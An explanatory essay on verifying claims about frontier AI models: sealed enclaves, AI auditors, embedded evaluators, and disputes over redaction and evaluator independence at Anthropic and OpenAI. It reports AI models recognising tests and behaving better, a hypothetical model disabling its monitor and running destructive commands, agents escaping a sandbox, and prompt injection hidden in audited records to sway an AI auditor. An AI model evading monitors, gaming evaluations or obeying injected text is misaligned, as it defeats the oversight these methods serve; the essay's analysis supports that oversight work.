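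| The same run on rented or hidden chips | The cloud company or chip seller, an intelligence agency, or a whistleblower | Sales and rental records, payments, or someone who knows about it |
| A run that uses 5% of a declared site's capacity for a month | Embedded evaluators, if the job records are honest | The scheduling system, stored checkpoints and the engineers who ran the jobs |
| A fine-tune or small distilled model | Staff, or an evaluator who comes across it | Stored weights, internal tools and everyday conversations |

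An inspector with only an API account could not detect any of these, nor could one who received enclave results for a declared model. A power meter outside the building might strengthen a suspicion about a very large run, but its makers would first have to show that it works in a real data centre.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic may be able to notice a model that nobody mentioned. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, as thezvi reports, so METR has no way to check what the company's other chips were used for.

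## Which questions can be fixed before anyone looks?

Inspectors searching for undeclared models can't follow a fixed plan, because a strange file name or an engineer's remark may change what they look for next. But enclaves and proofs require both sides to agree on the inputs, the calculation and the form of the answer before either hands over a secret. Some claims about the research model suit these methods much better than others.

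### Turning claims into computations

Identity is the easiest claim to write as a computation, since two hashes of the weights either match or they don't. An auditor can also keep checking after the first test. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme for auditing companies that sell access to language models. The auditor sends a few random queries that look like ordinary requests and makes the company prove how it computed the answers. This catches a company that substitutes another model on a large scale. If the research model's developer used another model for one secret project, a few random queries would probably miss it.

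The enclave benchmarks of Schnabl and colleagues also perform a computation, and its result is a capability score. The overseer can fix 200 hacking tasks in advance and ask how many the research model solves. But the overseer wants to know whether the model could break into a network by any route, and no list of tasks covers every route.

Whether a question about training data can be fixed in advance depends on how precisely someone can describe the material. A program can check whether any of 10,000 known documents appear in the data. To estimate how much of the data is dual-use, it needs a classifier, whose mistakes can badly distort the estimate. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million documents are dual-use, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 9,000 dual-use documents and 99,900 others, so the reported total will be almost 11 times the true one.

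An evaluator can test safeguards by running a fixed set of attacks and counting how many get past the filters. The count leaves out attacks nobody has thought of, and some staff may reach the model without going through the filters.

Evaluators have no agreed formula for measuring alignment. They can count how often the research model lies or disables a monitor in set scenarios, but someone then has to judge what the counts mean. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals, a conclusion that no single score could establish.

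Some aspects of internal use can be calculated from logs, such as the share of alerts that someone opened within an hour, but that figure doesn't show whether the engineers thought about the alerts.

The causes of an incident are the hardest to specify beforehand, because a list of possible causes may leave out the real one. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had to work out the agents' motives from their transcripts and messages.

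| Claim | Can the parties write it as a computation? | Evidence and suitable methods | What a true answer leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes, as a score on fixed tasks | Weights and hidden tasks in an enclave, or a proof if the tasks are short | Whether better instructions, tools or more attempts would raise the score |
| Identity | Yes | Hashes, signed statements from working servers, or random queries with proofs | Whether a few requests go to another model |
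| Training data | Partly | The data and a record tying it to the training run, with a sealed search | What the model learned from the data |
| Safeguards | Partly | Attacks on the working filters, and an audit of where the filters run | New attacks and unfiltered routes |
| Alignment | Only for particular behaviours | Scenarios, chains of thought, activations and training records, with evaluators to interpret them | How the model acts when it believes nobody is watching |
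| Internal use | Only for counts from logs | Sealed queries on permissions and alerts, plus interviews or embedded evaluators | Activity outside the logs |
| Incident causes | Rarely | Transcripts, infrastructure records, the model and staff, with investigators on site | Causes that left no record |

### How a correctly run test can mislead

An enclave can show that the agreed program ran on the agreed model, but not that the program measured what the overseer cares about.

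A test understates what a model can do if evaluators give the model poor instructions, weak tools or too few attempts. Suppose the research model solves a hacking task on 5% of attempts. A test with one attempt would usually record a failure, but someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Evaluators need time to draw out a model's full ability. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says independent evaluations often need at least 20. A sealed test could leave even less time if both sides had to review code during the same period.

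The model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. An enclave hides the questions from the developer but not from the model, which has to read them. The model might guess that the task isn't real from an invented company name or a network with only three machines. If it then behaves better than usual, the hardware will sign a record that is accurate for the test but doesn't show how the model normally behaves. Evaluators could look for hidden signs of awareness in the activations, but only if the agreed program allows it.

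Even if a model performs as well as it can, the test may be the wrong one. A test is valid to the extent that its results support the conclusions people draw from them. In the earlier example of an audit by proof, the research model had to label 1,000 commands as safe or destructive. It could label every command correctly and still run a destructive one because that was the quickest way to finish a job.

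Mallen told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, because testing several interacting agents involves more sources of variation than testing one model. Conrad Stosz of Transluce still counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. A rule that releases only the total score would stop evaluators from spotting a broken tool or a badly worded task in the individual answers.

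### Agents need tools, time and sometimes a network

Testing how well an agent can hack requires letting it run commands, write files and contact other machines. The evaluator can put a practice network inside the sealed environment, but both sides then have to review every tool and simulated machine as well as the model's code.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent, unlike an ordinary program, may change its strategy halfway through a test. It may plan again, write itself a new tool or delegate part of the work. If the intended route fails, the real internet may become useful to it. Evaluators also sometimes switch off safeguards to observe behaviour that the safeguards would suppress. A simulated environment is therefore safe only if the agent can't find a way out, and OpenAI's agents did find one in July 2026.

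Since the incidents of 2026, governments have paid more attention to the dangers of AI testing. Lu cites joint guidance from three US agencies on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, as well as Australian guidance on securing AI testing environments.

Lu recommends two layers of containment. Evaluators may relax safeguards in an inner sandbox, while the controls on an outer boundary remain active. Supervisors outside the sandbox assess risky actions before the agent can take them, and a monitor records what the agent does without giving the agent feedback. When a test has to stop, the controls must also cancel jobs the agent scheduled or delegated, and a separate checker confirms that nothing is still running. Lu reports no trial of this design.

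Such supervision is hard to combine with a double-blind test, because someone has to watch the agent. The developer would see the evaluator's tasks if it watched, and an evaluator watching in detail might learn how the developer's agent works. An automatic monitor could watch on behalf of both and release only an alarm, but Lu wants people to decide the difficult cases, using explanations and supporting evidence.

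### An AI auditor that forgets what it read

Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of tester. Hard-coded tests can't change in response to results. Human inspectors can adapt their tests, but the intermediate results they see may contain secrets. One proposed remedy is to physically isolate inspectors who volunteer for it. AI auditors could also design new tests as they work, then have their memory wiped.

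*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. An informal name for it is an "auditor in a box". Suppose the overseer wants to know whether engineers closed any serious alert about the research model without a good reason. A simple program can't judge the reasons, but a language model could read them.

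1. The developer and the overseer agree on an AI model to act as auditor, its exact instructions, the records it may read and the permitted answers, YES and NO.
2. They load the auditor into a sealed environment, such as an enclave, and check that it is running the agreed software.
3. The developer sends the encrypted alert log and the engineers' notes. The overseer can add secrets of its own, such as warning signs it doesn't want the developer to know about.
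4. The auditor reads everything, and a separate filter blocks any output except YES or NO.
5. Both sides receive the answer, and the environment erases everything else.

Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* similarly suggests having an AI model inside an enclave read secret code and score it for weaknesses and backdoors, which attestation alone wouldn't reveal.

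The arrangement requires that the auditor retain nothing between audits, that the parties be able to verify what goes in and out, and that the auditor be both trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues say that current technology meets all three requirements only partly, and that its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. For example, they wrote in 2025 that protected H100 and H200 GPUs had no built-in way to ensure that everything had been erased, so operators had to use measures such as turning the power off and on.

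### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points, coloured each point with one of three colours, and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, whether any two connected points had the same colour. The model was right only 35% of the time, but it did better at writing a program to check the colours. Newer models are much stronger, but an auditor should still use ordinary code when a question has a precise answer.

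In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tested something closer to an audit, using the public code behind 21 computer science papers and treating it as secret. One AI agent broke a broad question into small ones. A second agent, the auditor, searched the code and could answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

Given the right paper, the system concluded that the code fully implemented it in 18 of the 21 cases, and Rowstron's own inspection supported the three exceptions. Given a paper chosen at random from the others, the system correctly answered no every time. It also found that the draft paper for Rowstron's own project described a limit on questions that the code didn't yet contain.

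The answers to vaguer questions were less stable. Three questions, such as whether the code was complete, didn't involve the paper, so changing the paper shouldn't have affected their answers. But 18 of those 63 answers (29%) changed between the two runs. Rowstron gives the share as under 20%, which is true only if the answers about the papers are included. The answer to whether all the cryptography was correct changed for 8 of the 21 projects.

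Rowstron used Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files, to review the results instead of checking every answer by hand. Its verdict differed from the auditor's on 11 answers. In one case the auditor had judged a project complete, but according to the tool, the project's source files were empty shells. The tool and the auditor both relied on Gemini models, so their agreement on the other answers is weak evidence that those answers were right.

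If answers varied between runs, a developer could keep asking for another run until it passed. A bad set of records with a 30% chance of passing each time would have a 76% chance of passing at least once in four independent runs. The parties would need the same limits on repeated attempts as for a benchmark. A developer that received a wrong verdict would still need a way to appeal, for example by submitting further evidence under a new question that both sides had approved.

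### Instructions hidden in the records

The auditor has to read material that the developer controls, and the developer could hide instructions in it, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Rowstron concedes that his system can't prevent a developer from planting hidden instructions in the files, so he relies on deterrence. The developer commits to a hash of every file before the audit starts, and both the developer and the auditor sign a running record of what the auditor reads. A developer that plants an instruction therefore leaves signed evidence of it. But only the developer can decrypt the detailed report, so an overseer would have to suspect the trick and then get the developer or a court to reveal the report. The overseer could also use one of its questions to ask whether the files contain signs of an injection, although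 the hidden text might influence that answer too.

The research model writes code and notes for the company, so it could plant instructions in them without the developer's knowledge. The hashes would not help, because the instructions would already be there when the developer committed to the files.

### What a short verdict gives away

Rowstron allows four possible answers to each question, so each answer reveals at most 2 bits and 40 questions reveal at most 80, far too little to copy a model's weights. But a single answer could still reveal whether the developer uses a particular training method. Rowstron suggests letting the developer approve each question before the auditor answers it, but the developer could then block the most important one, as it can with PySyft.

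Longer answers are more useful but leak more. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran three small language models in a real enclave and asked them about documents with secret details such as names and places. On one reading task, hostile questions made two of the models reveal secrets every time. They then trained the models to resist these questions and added a second model to find and rewrite answers that leaked secrets. The leak rate for hostile questions fell to 3% or less, while answers to ordinary questions stayed almost as accurate.

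Even at 3%, someone who asked 40 hostile questions would have about a 70% chance of learning a secret, if each attempt were independent. The true rate may be higher, because Duddu and He counted only leaks of details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive, such as names, dates and phone numbers. An AI developer would also want to protect ideas. The model's response time can leak information too, since longer answers take longer to write, so Duddu and He made the model produce a fixed number of tokens every time.

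A very short verdict can leave out something important that nobody asked about. While reading alerts about the research model, the auditor might find evidence that someone had stolen the weights, but it could answer only YES or NO to the agreed question. The parties could add a third answer that calls in a human investigator. They would then need to agree on what the investigator could see.

### Who supplies the auditor?

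Rowstron's experiments only simulated the enclave, and the auditor sent material from the files to a Gemini model on Google's servers, which a rival AI developer would be unlikely to accept. Rowstron's more private alternative is to run a small open model, such as Llama-8B, inside the enclave, but that model would be a less capable auditor. The GLM-5.1 test has since shown that much larger open models can run in enclaves.

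If the auditor is an open model, both sides can inspect it, but the developer can also practise privately on an identical copy until it finds wording that fools it. A closed model would be harder to practise on, but one side would have to trust the other, or an outside supplier, not to have trained the auditor to favour someone or to leak secrets through its verdicts.

The parties could also take a majority vote of several models from different suppliers. If each of five models were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. Models trained on similar data probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

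Another design gives each side its own AI agent. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyses a negotiation in an enclave between agents for an inventor and an investor. The inventor's agent can reveal the invention because the enclave deletes the conversation if the agents don't reach a deal. In the paper's economic model, the agents sometimes make mistakes, but spending caps and minimum conditions for accepting a deal preserve most of the benefit. An AI developer's agent could explain trade secrets to an overseer's agent in a similar way.

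The developer's agent would need to know whether the environment was sealed. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, gave ten models made-up evidence about whether their environment was secure and measured how much they revealed about an invention, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.30 to 0.45 when the instructions merely claimed that the environment was secure. With a successful attestation check, it was only 0.47, and three of the models revealed less after the check than before. A failed check cut the average to 0.09. Bottazzi and Park used no real enclave, but their results are a good reason to have ordinary software check the attestation and withhold the secrets until it passes.

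For now, an AI auditor may be most useful for repeating questions that people have already discovered. Suppose an embedded evaluator found that engineers were closing alerts without reading them. The evaluator could turn that finding into an agreed question and test the auditor on old cases with known answers. The auditor could then check new records every week. The evaluator would still have to return periodically, because the company's systems would change and new problems would need new questions.

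## Who decides what evaluators see and publish?

When an AI auditor or an embedded evaluator checks a developer's records, somebody has to approve the question, grant access to the records and decide how much of the answer the public may read. In structured transparency, these decisions are called flow governance. Suppose evaluators find that the research model switched off its monitor in 12 of 400 jobs, and that a new feature of its architecture kept its plans out of the written chain of thought. The overseer needs the whole finding. The developer regards the architecture as one of its most valuable secrets, but the 12 jobs are merely embarrassing. If the developer had full control over the report, it could remove both facts by claiming they were confidential.

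### Trade secrets and unwelcome findings

Developers have good reasons to want some control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. A full account of how the research model got past its monitor would also show other people's models how to do it. Evaluators may also go on to work for a rival. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working inside another at the same time. Having employees watch would protect secrets, but staff would probably speak less freely with a colleague listening.

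Evaluators worry that developers will use the same powers to remove findings they dislike. Earlier arrangements made that possible. OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, "where possible and relevant". METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post about the safety tests on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to OpenAI for review and approval. Reuters has seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on their contractors.

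Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions, but acknowledged that in some of their choices they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

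### The October 2026 negotiations

In September Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

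Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

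The replies contradict the unnamed sources less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some reports, and a company that decides what counts as confidential can remove a lot from a report without approving every sentence.

Evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation in a public letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On 14 October METR added proposals for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

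### What the agreements allow

The terms below for Anthropic's evaluators come from Reuters and Clubic. The terms for OpenAI's evaluators come from Apollo's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Agreement | What the developer can do to the report | What the evaluator can do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, with no veto over findings | Object to a redaction in public without revealing what it covers |
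| Anthropic and SecureBio | Refuse to approve publication | Ask for wider rights, which Anthropic will consider after the current review |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Request redactions of any non-public information, and block all results about internal-only models | Say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and give a board committee the full findings |

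Under METR's terms, evaluators could publish that the research model had switched off its monitor in 12 jobs. Apollo could publish the conclusion too, but OpenAI could remove the transcripts that supported it. Transluce couldn't publish any of it, because the research model is internal-only and Transluce's public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released. Transluce will still have access to at least one internal-only model at OpenAI.

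"Non-public information" is also a much broader category than trade secrets. It covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees, including a log full of unread alerts.

OpenAI's promise to Apollo not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable helps, but OpenAI could still benefit from redacting an unfavourable finding for a legitimate reason. It could redact part of the example finding, for instance, because it also touches on the architecture. Access has the same problem, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, though not merely because it could be unfavourable.

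Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, which here means a formal statement by the company rather than a chip's signature. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from an engineer's mistakes in casual conversation. It also makes it risky for an engineer to tell Apollo something that managers would rather keep quiet, because Apollo may have to ask those managers to confirm it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak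 to more people, but under these rules an employee would have no way to raise a concern privately.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Apollo has complained about the scope of its assignment. In December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

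Apollo Research could complain because it had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency." If Apollo hadn't had that right, readers might have mistaken a narrow inspection for a broad one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

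The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal messages to that person to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

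OpenAI says an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, describes a breach that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in an open letter. The company denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns, but has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

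The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, but he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter also says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three told the Journal they never received a written explanation. They had been warning colleagues that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control.

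Outsiders can't tell who is right, since neither side has published the messages. Disappearing messages could conceal a leak, but many people use them out of caution. The case affects evaluators either way. The researchers say their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak freely, and an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. A written list of what staff may not tell evaluators, like the exclusions in Anthropic's agreement with METR, would help honest employees and make a real leak easier to prove.

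### How to redact a report without hiding its findings

Agreeing in advance on the categories of information a developer can remove stops it from inventing a reason after it has read the report. The parties might allow it to remove customer data, details of the architecture and weaknesses that engineers haven't yet fixed, and require it to name a category for every cut. They can check a cut by asking whether the developer would have removed the same sentence if the result had been good. For example, if it would publish "the model never switched off its monitor", it can't claim that "the model switched off its monitor 12 times" reveals a trade secret.

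Evaluators can use a public note to tell readers whether a redaction matters. METR said at the top of its Hugging Face report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions "except where explicitly noted". It used almost the same wording for all four companies in its Frontier Risk Report. Charnock and colleagues want every evaluator to say whether redactions are material. Readers can learn from such a note that evidence is missing, but not how bad that evidence was.

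Somebody with authority over the developer can read a fuller version of the findings than the public sees. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar escalation to boards, and to a government body when a particularly serious concern remains unresolved. A board that receives the full findings can order changes, but it may keep quiet to protect the company, so the developer should also have to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress.

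Delaying publication can sometimes replace permanent redaction. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and published more detailed findings in May. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for "responsible disclosure periods". If the developer needs a month to fix the research model's monitor, the evaluators can publish the number of incidents immediately and the method a month later.

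When the developer and evaluator disagree about a redaction, a third party can check the full text against the categories they agreed could be redacted, much as METR checked the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. If METR wrote the report, someone else would have to do the check. Judges do something similar when they read a disputed document in private before deciding whether a party must disclose it. The third party needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a real secret, and will then know that secret too.

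### Who pays and who picks the team

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture fits these criteria poorly. Besides the direct payments, each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the field their partnership covers, according to Clubic. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to a report cited by thezvi. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might still want to buy it.

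Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Nuclear inspectors accept similar vetting. But a developer could use vetting to exclude a persistent critic, so evaluators should report how many people the developer rejected.

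Evaluators with independent funding would still depend on developers for access. A nonprofit can find another donor, but only the developer can let it inspect the research model.

### Who can force a developer to open up

The White House accord lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures, but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews. Some laws go further. Charnock and colleagues say that Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year.

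The European Commission can evaluate models itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts.

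The Commission can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 78 protects developers by requiring the Commission and its experts to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules come close to structured transparency, but they rely on officials to follow them and include no technical barrier.

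The Commission's power under Article 92 may not extend to the research model. The Act mainly governs models that a company places on the EU market, and a developer could argue that a model used only by its own engineers falls outside it. The Commission could answer that, according to the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. News coverage of the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't mention the Commission using Article 92. If the Commission did use it, the public might see little of the results because of the confidentiality rules.

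### What would show that an evaluator is independent

A favourable report is weak evidence about whether an evaluator is independent, because a safe model and a compliant evaluator can both produce one. Suppose an independent evaluator would publish a serious criticism in 40% of its assessments and a compliant one in 5%. One such criticism would raise the odds that the evaluator is independent eightfold. One clean report would raise the odds that it is compliant by a factor of only about 1.6, so the public would need several clean reports to learn much.

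METR has published some unwelcome findings, including new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The Journal reports that OpenAI redacted some of what METR could share about the monitoring. The evidence that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings would be more convincing if a report that gave a developer strong reasons to stop using a model were published unaltered and on time, even shortly before a product launch or share sale. It would be stronger still if the developer then invited the same evaluators back.

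Readers would also need to know that nobody had altered the report. The evaluator could publish a hash of the finished text before the developer saw it. If the developer asked for no changes, anyone could hash the published report and check that the hashes match. If the developer asked for redactions, a board committee or regulator with the full version could check it against the hash, then confirm that the published report differs only by the redactions.

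Transluce began its six weeks at OpenAI in early December 2026. It has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.
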